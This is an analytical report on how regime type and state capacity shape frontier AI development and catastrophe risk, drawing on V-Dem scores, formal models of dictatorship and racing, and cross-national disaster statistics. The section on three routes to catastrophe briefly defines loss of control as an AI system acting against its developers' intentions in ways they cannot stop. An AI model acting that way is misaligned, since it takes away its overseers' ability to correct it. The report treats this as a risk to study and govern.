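# How regime type and state capacity shape frontier AI development and catastrophe risk

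## Regimes, state capacity and the countries that build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies build these systems, but governments decide which rules developers must follow, who inspects models before release, and who is told when something goes wrong. A recurring worry in AI governance is that some governments would do this worse than others, and that a catastrophe would be more likely if an authoritarian or badly run state controlled the most capable systems. Catastrophe here means an event that causes mass loss of life or comparable damage and that a state cannot at first manage.

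The worry conflates regime type with state capacity, which vary separately. Regime type is how rulers gain and lose office and what limits them while they hold it. State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, enforce rules and otherwise carry out its decisions. A dictatorship may have an excellent civil service, while a democracy may struggle to collect its taxes.

### Democracy, autocracy and the kinds of autocracy

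Voters can remove their rulers through free and fair elections in a democracy but not in an autocracy. Some political scientists rate countries on a scale of how democratic they are. Others study who holds power within an autocracy, which such a scale does not measure.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, mainly rates countries on scales. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and combines its measures into indices. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers voting, freedom of speech and association, and whether elected officials govern in practice. The liberal part covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and how far the courts and legislature check the executive.

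A second V-Dem measure sorts countries into four classes. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. An electoral democracy meets that standard, and a liberal democracy also has working constraints on the executive and equality before the law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are so close to the line between autocracy and democracy that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

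Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, instead classified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries of more than a million people, by which group controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. The ruling party has this control in a dominant-party regime, a royal family has it in a monarchy, and a body of officers who can restrain one another has it in a military regime. In a personalist regime, one leader has discretion over policy and appointments, and neither a party nor an army can check him. They count an elected government as an autocracy from the date it takes the step that limits later competition, such as arresting opposition politicians.

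A general who rules alone therefore counts as personalist. To distinguish him from the head of a real junta, the coders recorded, for example, who controlled the security apparatus and whether the dictator had had other officers killed or jailed. In a rival data set, José Antonio Cheibub and colleagues counted a regime as military if the dictator had ever served in the military. That rule is easier to replicate, but it groups constrained and unconstrained rulers together.

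This distinction matters because democracy scales miss it. Polity, an older scale, gives military and personalist regimes similar scores, yet their leaders face different prospects. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist leaders met exile, prison or death after losing office, against 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. A ruler who expects prison has more reason to gamble to stay in power, which they offer as one possible reason personalist dictators start more wars. The evidence is correlational, and they present this part of their work as preliminary.

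Under these definitions, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, and China in 2010 was a dominant-party regime. China's current classification is less clear. Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, after the data end, and in 2018 the legislature removed the term limit on his presidency. China may have become a personalist regime since then, or the party may still constrain Xi. We should expect different behaviour from China in each case, and V-Dem's score does not help determine which is correct.

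### State capacity

State capacity does not follow from regime type. Denmark and Liberia are both democracies, but Denmark, which tops V-Dem's index at 0.88, has a highly effective state, while Liberia (0.42) has trouble funding and staffing basic services. Singapore has one of the world's most capable civil services, and V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy (0.36). South Sudan is a closed autocracy (0.06) whose government barely administers much of its own territory. China's score is almost the same (0.04), but its state is far more able to build a railway or enforce a regulation.

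Low-capacity states thus include both democracies and autocracies, but the common measures do not fully separate regime type from capacity. V-Dem's liberal component includes an indicator for rigorous and impartial public administration, so poor administration can lower a state's democracy score. V-Dem also classifies Haiti, Libya and Yemen as closed autocracies, whereas Geddes and colleagues code countries without a central government separately. A researcher who found more disasters in V-Dem's closed autocracies might partly be measuring the effect of state collapse.

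State technical capacity also matters for AI. It is the part of state capacity that rests on expert staff, testing facilities and access to AI systems. A government can collect taxes well and still have nobody who can evaluate a model.

### Six countries and their scores

The United States and China build most of the leading systems. Britain and France have strong research sectors, and the two Gulf monarchies have money and energy for data centres. The figures below come from Nord and colleagues and describe 2025.

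| Country | V-Dem class | Liberal Democracy Index | Rank of 179 | Electoral part | Liberal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Liberal democracy (near the lower border) | 0.80 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy (near the upper border) | 0.69 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| United States | Electoral democracy (near the upper border) | 0.57 | 51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 155 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
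| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.05 | 167 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 171 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. In the last of those years the country dropped from 20th place to 51st and lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues call it the largest one-year fall in an American record that starts in 1789. Much of the fall comes from weaker legislative constraints on the president, which went from 0.86 to 0.61, while judicial constraints slipped only from 0.90 to 0.84. Elections did not contribute, because V-Dem re-rates them only in election years and the 2025 score still uses the rating of the 2024 vote. The next edition will include the November 2026 midterms.

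Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, in a commentary printed with the report, complain of inflated language and call the borders between classes arbitrary. The scores support the second criticism, since Italy is classed as a liberal democracy at 0.64 and Canada as an electoral one at 0.74. But the four accept the American figures and also describe the fall as the largest in the country's history. It came in a year when 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change. The 0.18-point fall therefore matters a good deal, even though the change of class means little. The United States remains far from China on the scale, but its legislature has weakened as a veto holder, that is, as a body that must consent before policy can change.

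### Who builds frontier AI, and how far China trails

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one capability index. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Epoch AI lists its Gemini models as American. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, are close behind the frontier, and France's Mistral is further back.

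The United States also has the most compute (the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models), followed by China. The Gulf states have no frontier developer but want to host compute. In 2025, two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh, announced very large data-centre projects that rely on American chips.

The latest published estimate of the Chinese lag is six to seven months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, attributed this figure to Epoch AI in late November and added that the lag could reach nine months. The estimate is close to the average lag on Epoch AI's index since 2023, which is seven months, with a range of four to 14.

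Two government testing bodies disagree about whether the gap between US and Chinese models is growing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found the gap widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. (Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models.) The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. The American testers found DeepSeek nearly level with the best US models in mathematics but well behind in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. The Decoder also suspects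 the American centre of a political agenda and points to an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has held fairly steady.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports a performance gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. This sounds much smaller than the other estimates but need not contradict them, because a gap of a few percent in score can be a gap of months in time. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models from any country trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which equalled about four months. Leading models score around 150 on that index, so 8 points is roughly 5 percent. Months are the more useful unit here. If some level of capability is dangerous, a lag of half a year means that Chinese developers reach it half a year after American ones, and both governments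 have to deal with it.

Other governments may have to as well. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Somebody can misuse a model in a different country from the one that oversees its developer.

### Three routes from government to catastrophe

Government could matter because it makes accidents likelier, because it makes deliberate harm likelier, or because it makes errors harder to reverse.

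Accidents include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. The argument against autocracy is that subordinates hide bad news from superiors who can ruin them, and a censored press cannot report it. In democracies, companies lobby against inspection, and a government facing an election may favor immediate growth and delay safety rules. Low state capacity is a hazard under either regime because inspectors without expertise or legal powers will find little. If autocracies disclose a smaller share of their accidents, a simple count will make them look safer than they are, an error known as reporting bias.

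The risk of deliberate harm depends on who rules and what they can do. Malevolence is a lasting disposition to harm or exploit others. Autocracy might bring more malevolent people to power or make them harder to remove, and these could include rulers who would use AI to seize or keep office. Competence, the ability to choose means that achieve one's ends, makes an ordinary leader safer but a malevolent one more dangerous. State capacity has the same effect, because the expert staff who prevent accidents under a decent government would also serve a cruel one.

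The last route is lock-in, the persistence of a policy or technology after its harm is known, because reversing it has become very difficult or politically impossible. An autocrat who faces no veto holders can cancel a bad policy quickly, but only if he learns of the harm and will admit the error, because nobody else can cancel it. A democracy with many veto holders is slower to adopt a bad policy and also slower to drop one, especially once an industry depends on it. Some decisions are irreversible under any government. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, no state can recall the copies.

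A regime can do well on one of these routes and badly on another, so whether autocracy raises the total risk depends on the size of each effect and on which kind of catastrophe one thinks is most likely in the first place.

### The limits of comparing two countries

Frontier AI developers are based in the United States, with close rivals in China. One country is a democracy and the other an autocracy, but they also differ in income, legal tradition, access to chips and how their companies make money. If Chinese developers turned out to publish fewer safety tests, regime type might be the reason, but so might any of these other differences. With only two countries to compare, nobody can estimate the effect of regime type while holding even one other factor constant.

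Because of the lag, a comparison made on a single date sets the leader against a follower whose models are half a year behind and may need less testing. It would be fairer to compare developers when their models reach the same capability. The cases are also not independent. The House Homeland Security Committee contends that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee has an interest in saying so, but to the extent that Chinese developers copy American ones, their practices reflect more than their own government's influence. Since both states have high capacity, comparing them provides no evidence about states with low capacity.

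Adding the other four countries is of limited help because none of them has a frontier developer by Epoch AI's count, and so none has a record of governing one. The fall in the American score is not a clean before-and-after test either, because the models changed a great deal over the same year. To separate the effect of regime type from other factors, researchers need to study hazards that many countries have handled for decades, such as epidemics, nuclear reactors and aircraft, and then argue that the findings apply to AI.

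## What formal models predict about rulers, information and risk

Economists and political scientists built formal models of dictatorship long before frontier AI existed. In a formal model, the modeller specifies what each actor wants, knows and can do, then derives what each would choose. Such models can give reasons to expect more catastrophes under one regime than another, but they can't show how large the difference is, because that depends on facts the modeller has to assume.

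### Accountability

Selectorate theory explains policy by the number of people a leader must satisfy. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define two groups in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the coalition is a large fraction of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be millions of party members, while the coalition is a few hundred officials and officers.

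The leader divides a budget between public goods, which benefit everyone, and private rewards, which only coalition members receive. He stays in power if the coalition prefers his offer to a challenger's. Suppose an inspection service costs $100 million. A leader with a coalition of 1,000 could instead pay each member $100,000, and most would take the money. With a coalition of 50 million, the same sum comes to $2 each, so the inspection service looks like the better offer.

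The ratio between the two groups also affects supporters' loyalty. A supporter who defects to a challenger may not get a place in the new coalition. If 10 million people are eligible for 1,000 places, his chance is about one in 10,000, so he has good reason to stick with a leader who governs badly. Policy failure therefore threatens such a leader's hold on power less than it would an elected leader's.

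Protection against catastrophe is a public good, so the theory implies that small-coalition regimes will provide too little of it. The implication is strongest for harms that fall on people outside the coalition, such as a chemical leak in a distant province. It is weaker for a loss of control that would kill coalition members too, because they have a private reason to prevent it. Large-coalition regimes may also provide too little protection, because voters rarely notice a disaster that inspectors prevented, and an elected leader may gain more by spending on something visible. The statistical support for the theory is contested. In 2008 its four originators accepted a criticism of how some of their tests handled control variables, but they maintained that coalition size still predicts the provision of public goods.

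Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added the threat of revolution. Free information and free assembly are public goods, but they also help people organise a revolt. A threatened leader can suppress them or appease the population with more public goods, and the choice depends partly on where his revenue comes from. A government funded by oil or foreign aid can more easily suppress them, because its income doesn't depend on a productive population. A free press would also report industrial accidents, so a ruler who closes it to prevent a revolt loses those reports too.

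### Loyal or competent subordinates

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in "Dictators and their Viziers", asked why autocrats so often surround themselves with mediocre people. In their model, a dictator hires a vizier, a close subordinate whom plotters may try to recruit. A competent vizier is better at his job but also better at judging which plots will succeed.

In an invented example, half of all plots are strong and succeed 90% of the time, and half are weak and succeed 10% of the time. A vizier who joins a plot gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. An incompetent vizier can't tell the plots apart, so he expects a payoff of −0.5 from joining one and stays loyal. A competent vizier, equally ambitious and facing the same punishment, recognises the strong plots and joins only those, for an expected payoff of +0.7. The dictator can't easily secure his loyalty by promising rewards,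 because nobody can force the dictator to keep a promise once the danger has passed.

One result from formal models is that dictators, especially weak ones who face many plots, give up competence for loyalty. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. A capable subordinate has better prospects if the dictator falls, and so has less reason to protect him.

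*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the two economists behind the vizier paper, calls the paper's model a "toy model", one that gives a rough idea of how things work but is poor at precise forecasts. The model also applies only to people close enough to power to help remove the ruler. The commander of a military AI programme might be one of them, but an engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour probably isn't. A dictator could therefore hire excellent engineers but put a loyalist in charge, and their warnings would have to pass through someone who may not understand them.

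Elected leaders also appoint loyalists, but a president who loses office usually retires, while most of the personalist leaders Geddes and colleagues studied fared far worse. The pressure to appoint loyalists should therefore be greatest in personalist regimes and weaker where a party or royal family protects its members.

### What the ruler can know

Wintrobe (2001) defined the dictator's dilemma as the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has. People who fear punishment will praise the ruler whether or not they like him, so the more he represses them, the less he learns from their praise. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book, Wintrobe argued that a ruler can't find out what his subjects actually think by threatening them or by paying them enormous sums. Because repression alone can't secure him, he also has to buy loyalty.

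Dictators differ in what they want power for. Wintrobe's earlier model, *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, contrasts a ruler who spends as little as possible on staying in office, so that he can live in luxury, with one who wants as much power over the population as he can get. Both could have the same score on a democracy index, but the first has little reason to run a risky frontier AI project unless it makes money, while the second might want one very much.

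Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, questioned whether repression makes an autocrat less secure. In their model, an opposition decides whether to challenge a ruler, who decides whether to mobilise his security forces. A larger repressive apparatus is better at putting down unrest, but it makes unrest harder to predict. If repression is heavy enough, the ruler must either mobilise when there may be no threat or hold back when there may be one. But his opponents can't see how popular he is either, which makes a challenge riskier for them, so repression may leave him safer on balance.

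This limits how far the dilemma applies to accidents. A ruler can benefit from ignorance that his opponents share, but ignorance does not make a reactor or an AI system safer.

These models concern political support, and applying them to technical failures requires assuming that officials hide failures for the same reason that subjects hide discontent. Suppose a warning must pass through four levels of officials, and each forwards 80% of the bad news it receives. The ruler hears 41% of warnings. If an independent newspaper or regulator would also discover half of the problems by itself, the share rises to 70%. These numbers are again invented. Managers in a private company also bury bad news, so a democracy's advantage would come from the independent channel, and only while that channel stays open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to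 promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. A democracy that classified its frontier projects would lose much of its advantage.

A state with high technical capacity can also test the AI systems itself. This removes some officials from the reporting chain, though the testers still have to report to someone.

### Variable decisions

An unchecked ruler may turn out to be excellent or disastrous, so the quality of decisions might vary more in autocracies. Studies of leaders test this prediction. If it holds, the average quality of decisions is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe.

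Suppose the quality of a government's decisions follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and any decision below −3 causes a catastrophe. In a steady regime with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of catastrophe per decision is 0.135%. In a variable regime with a standard deviation of 1.5, it is 2.28%, about 17 times as high, even though the average decision is equally good.

The variable regime would need a mean 1.5 higher to cause catastrophes no more often than the steady regime. With a mean only 1 higher, its typical decision would already beat about 84% of the steady regime's decisions, but it would still cause catastrophes almost three times as often.

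The ratio depends heavily on where the threshold lies:

| A catastrophe follows any decision below | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.28% | 9.12% | 4 |
| −3 | 0.135% | 2.28% | 17 |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.38% | about 120 |

So extra variability matters most for the rarest and worst outcomes. The size of the effect comes from assuming a normal distribution, which has very thin tails, and real decisions may follow a different pattern. But the example shows that strong leaders could get better results on average, as their defenders often claim, and still be more dangerous.

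### Veto holders

One way to reduce variability is to require more people's consent. In the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players, each veto holder accepts a proposal only if he prefers it to the status quo. Adding veto holders, or making them disagree more, shrinks the set of changes that can pass. This makes policy more stable, which is good or bad depending on what the status quo is.

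If two veto holders each independently block half of all proposals, a quarter get through. A harmful policy that had a 10% chance of adoption without the vetoes would have a 2.5% chance with them, and a protective policy's chance would fall from 60% to 15%. Because the vetoes cut the harmful policy's chance by 7.5 percentage points and the protective policy's by 45, they reduce expected damage only if the harmful policy would do more than six times as much damage as the protective one would prevent.

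Under the status quo, frontier AI developers may often do whatever no law forbids. A veto over new laws then protects developers, and an industry that wants to stop a testing requirement needs to persuade only one veto holder. A veto can instead prevent harm when the harmful act needs official approval, for example when a president needs the legislature's consent to give an AI system control over weapons.

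Both assumptions in the example are questionable. Courts and legislatures try to tell good proposals from bad ones. If each blocked 80% of harmful policies but only 20% of protective ones, the chances of adoption would be 0.4% for harmful policies and 38% for protective ones, which would be a very good tradeoff. Veto holders are also rarely independent. If one party controls both and they always vote alike, the second adds nothing, and the chances are 5% and 30%. The number of veto holders in a constitution is therefore a poor measure of how much they restrain anyone.

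### Can an autocracy stop a dangerous project faster?

One argument for autocracy is that a ruler without veto holders can order a dangerous AI project to stop the same day, while an elected government may have to pass a law and defend it in court. Samuel Hammond made a related point in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II*, arguing that Western democracies are unlikely ever to adopt controls as strict as China's rules against AI content that subverts state power, even if they could enforce them.

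To stop a dangerous project, a ruler must first learn of the danger and then want to act. In the reporting example, an autocrat hears 41% of warnings and a democratic government hears 70%. If each is willing to act on half of the warnings it hears, the autocrat halts about 20% of dangerous projects. The democratic government halts about 9% if only a quarter of its proposals survive the vetoes. With these numbers, the autocracy halts more dangerous projects despite having worse information.

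The answer changes if the project is the ruler's own. Suppose he is willing to stop such projects only one time in ten, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake or giving up a weapon. He then halts about 4% of them. A democracy could also halt more than 9%, because an executive may have emergency powers that need no new law. The comparison depends mainly on the ruler's willingness to stop, and the Chinese rules that Hammond described are weak evidence about that. They show that the state acts strictly when AI threatens the party's hold on power. A loss of control over AI might threaten it too, but the state would respond to that threat only if somebody convinced the leadership in time.

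Speed also requires state capacity. An order to stop does little if the government can't find the data centre or if the local officials who should close it are on the developer's payroll.

### Despotism or impotence

The models discussed so far take the regime as given. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that advanced AI could change the regime itself. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across all decision-making tasks. Their essay is conceptual, with no equations or probabilities, and builds on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor". Free societies exist in this corridor, where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. A state that overpowers society is a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to keep order or protect rights is an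 "absent Leviathan".

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples by using a language model to score countries over time. Britain and the United States stay inside the corridor, with the American state somewhat more dominant. China leaves the corridor for state dominance after 1949. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, state and society both stay weak, which makes it the absent case.

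The push towards despotism starts with cheaper surveillance. Police officers now look at camera recordings after a crime, but software can review every feed continuously. Governments could then punish every minor offence, including acts that are illegal only because lawmakers expected officers to use discretion. Bullock and colleagues give a small example from 2022, when the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this, and the police mostly ignore it.

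AI agents could replace the government officials who now exercise judgement, and agencies could become single centralised systems. A few people could then control the whole administration. This would also weaken the constraint in the vizier model, where a ruler has to choose between loyal and competent subordinates because competent humans have ambitions of their own. An AI system that reliably obeyed him might offer both loyalty and competence. But he would have to be right about its reliability, and Bullock and colleagues stress that nobody has solved that problem.

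AI pushes states towards impotence when it spreads faster outside government than inside it. Citizens and companies could use it to build financial structures that tax inspectors can't follow, create fake identities, or coordinate an insurgency. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than officials can monitor. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, Hammond treats something like this as the default outcome, with slower governments fragmenting or retreating to a few core functions.

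Whether AI raises or lowers state capacity thus depends on who adopts it first, and Bullock and colleagues don't estimate which outcome is more likely. Both could also happen at once, since a government might become very good at watching its citizens but still be unable to oversee the company that supplies the software. Their third area of concern, democratic input, shows how this could happen in a democracy. If AI "digital twins" voted or lobbied on citizens' behalf, anyone who could manipulate the twins could distort what the government hears from its voters. Bullock and colleagues propose human oversight of automated agencies and technology that protects privacy, but slow governments are the least likely to put either in place.

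### Racing, under any regime

Competition can reduce safety even when the form of government plays no part. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. If the system is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

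Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ to overtake, and its payoff would then be at most *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, or equivalently, *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* exceeds 1.

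With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Extra teams raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the top two. When capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

Information about rivals also increases the danger, a result *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising. A team that can't see its rivals' progress doesn't know whether cutting safety would win it the race. The openness that helps a government discover accidents could therefore encourage risk-taking if it reveals only who is ahead.

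The model does not include a government. Regime type could enter it through enmity, since an American company may fear a Chinese victory more than one by another American company. But companies in a single democracy can produce the same result if they want the prize badly enough.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race between three labs. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power each lab devotes to research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. These figures are illustrative, since Gan fitted the model to the 18 months and the 75%, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

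Gan's comparison of policies is more useful than the absolute levels in his model. If one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. In the model, the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 doesn't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. If every lab immediately published its findings, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Gan concedes that real publication is partial and delayed, and that it also reaches foreign rivals. A binding rule needs a government that can measure and limit the computing power used for research, so state capacity matters more here than regime type, although no government can impose the rule on another country's labs.

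Researchers disagree about whether rivals must race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who race however large the catastrophe is. The catastrophe would hurt them equally whoever caused it, so it cancels out when they compare moving first with waiting, and they race because they fear coming second. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), reject the premise that racing is each side's best choice regardless of what the other does. They argue that the benefits of racing may be smaller than racers suppose and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If they are right, a government that holds back reduces the risk from its rival as well as from its own developers.

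In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Companies and governments are very different from people playing a game. Still, Chinese developers trail American ones by about half a year, so if they turned out to take more risks, their position in the race could explain it just as well as their government could.

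## Cross-national statistics on accidents, disasters and epidemics

Many countries have decades of records on factory explosions, plane crashes, floods and epidemics, so researchers can check whether autocracies do worse than democracies of similar wealth. Most of this research relies on the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), which the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium maintains. An event enters EM-DAT if at least ten people die, at least 100 need urgent help, or the government declares a state of emergency or appeals for international assistance.

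### Corruption, education and income

Research on industrial and transport accidents has looked more at corruption and income than at regime type. Yamamura (2011), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, counted the industrial, transport and other man-made accidents recorded in 86 countries from 1984 to 2008. The International Country Risk Guide, a commercial index, rates each government's corruption from 0 to 6, with higher scores for cleaner governments. Countries scoring above 3 averaged 1.17 disasters a year, while more corrupt countries averaged 2.58.

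That gap could simply reflect poverty or the huge populations of China and India. Yamamura therefore compared each country with itself over time, controlling for income, population and the size of the industrial sector. A one-point improvement in the corruption score was associated with about 9% fewer disasters. With a World Bank corruption index, rescaled to the same range and covering 92 countries from 1996 to 2008, the figure was about 20%. To check that corruption was the cause, Yamamura also used corruption levels predicted from each country's legal tradition and share of Catholics. Some of these estimates imply that a one-point improvement prevents more than three quarters of disasters. This is hard to believe, and legal tradition probably affects safety in other ways, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

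Yamamura suggests two mechanisms: unqualified pilots and drivers can buy licences, and officials favour new construction over maintenance because it brings in bribes. A developer could similarly bribe an AI inspector, but only in a country that requires inspections.

*Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) compared road deaths (adjusted for petrol use), workplace deaths and the safety ratings of national airlines. Countries that did badly on one measure usually did badly on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for much of the pattern. Lower corruption and more schooling both predicted a better score. Income didn't improve the prediction once the analysis included these two. But richer countries also tend to be less corrupt, and data from a single point in time can't separate the effects of income and corruption very well.

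A common factor behind road, workplace and airline safety would make these results easier to apply to AI, because a country that does badly on all three might also handle a new technology badly. But all three involve mature technologies with established rules, and the countries with the worst scores are poor and don't build frontier AI.

In *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, Tselios and Tompkins used data for 224 countries from 1960 to 2016 to model whether a country recorded any disaster in a given year, again comparing each country with itself. When income per person doubled, the odds of a natural disaster were about 42% lower. Their basic model showed no clear effect of income on technological disasters, but the odds of one rose steeply with population density. They conclude that socioeconomic factors matter more than political ones.

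Tselios and Tompkins's results support this only weakly. In their models that include measures of governance, which cover only 1996 to 2016, income has no clear effect and better governance is associated with more recorded disasters. Each extra point on the "voice and accountability" index, which measures political participation and media freedom on a scale of about five points, is associated with 91% higher odds of a recorded disaster. Better control of corruption is also associated with higher odds, whereas Yamamura found the opposite. Tselios and Tompkins suspect a problem with the governance data, but freer countries may also report more of their disasters. Their outcome measure is also crude, since it treats a year with one disaster the same as a year with 70.

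Economic policy could also explain differences that seem to come from regime type. Using data on 127 countries from 1981 to 2011, Blanton and Peksen (2018) found in *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* that major industrial disasters were more common where governments had liberalised their economies. Business-friendly regulation and openness to trade and capital were both associated with more disasters. In *Dying for Globalization?* (2017), which covers 1971 to 2012, they found that policies to remove trade barriers mattered more than trade itself. Industrial disasters could therefore become more likely in a democracy that deregulates or an autocracy that tries to attract foreign manufacturers.

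These findings are hard to reconcile. Yamamura found fewer disasters in countries with more trade and larger governments, while Tselios and Tompkins found more technological disasters where the public sector was larger. The effect of income may also change direction as a country develops. *Man-made disasters*, another cross-national analysis, provides evidence that safety worsens during early industrialisation and improves once incomes rise further.

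### Accidents under sanctions

McLean and Whang (2020), in *Do sanctions spell disaster?*, tested the effect of regime type more directly. Economic sanctions reduce a country's output, so its factories run less and have fewer chances to fail. But companies that lose revenue also spend less on safety, which makes the accidents that do happen more damaging. A government can prevent this by enforcing safety rules, and McLean and Whang argue that elected governments have more reason to do so because citizens can remove them. They found that sanctions increased accident damage in non-democracies but not in democracies.

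This is better evidence than a simple comparison of accident rates, because it compares how two kinds of government respond to the same kind of shock. The shocks may still differ in size. Iran and North Korea have faced much harsher sanctions than most democracies ever do, and milder sanctions give companies less reason to neglect safety. The mechanism could apply to AI, since American export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips, which might lead them to run fewer safety tests. The average behaviour of non-democracies is only weak evidence of whether the Chinese government would then step in.

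### Epidemic deaths

The largest published advantage for democracy is in epidemic deaths. McMann and Tisch (2021), in *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths*, combined EM-DAT's records with V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, measured the year before each epidemic began. Their preferred model covers 1,221 epidemics from 1963 to 2019, counting each affected country separately, and controls for population, region and urbanisation. It predicts about 67 deaths in an average epidemic for a country that scores 0 on the index and about 19 for one that scores 1, roughly 70% fewer.

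No country scores at either extreme. With the 2025 scores of China (0.04) and the United States (0.57), the same equation predicts about 47% fewer deaths for the United States than for China.

The estimate also depends on whether the model controls for health spending. When McMann and Tisch add this control, the reduction across the full scale falls from 70% to about 49%, in a smaller sample, and is no longer significant at the 5% level. They prefer the model without it because democracies may save lives partly by spending more on health. That is reasonable if democracy causes the spending, but if capable states tend both to fund hospitals and to be democratic, the 70% includes some of the effect of state capacity. General measures of capacity and income had no consistent effect in their models, however, which makes it harder to attribute the result to wealth.

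McMann and Tisch then tested each part of democracy separately. Fair elections, legislative constraints and judicial constraints were associated with fewer deaths, but freedom of expression and freedom of association weren't. This doesn't fit the argument that democracies are safer because a free press reports problems. McMann and Tisch had predicted this result, reasoning that people can also use these freedoms to spread misinformation and organise against health measures. Legislative constraints had the strongest association of the three, and are also the part of the American score that fell most in 2025.

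The sample limits the conclusions these results can support. Only 43 of the 1,221 observations come from countries that McMann and Tisch class as democratic, a group that excludes electoral democracies. About 59% of the recorded epidemics took place in sub-Saharan Africa, and cholera caused a third of them. The model explains less than a tenth of the variation in deaths.

### Democracy without a capable administration

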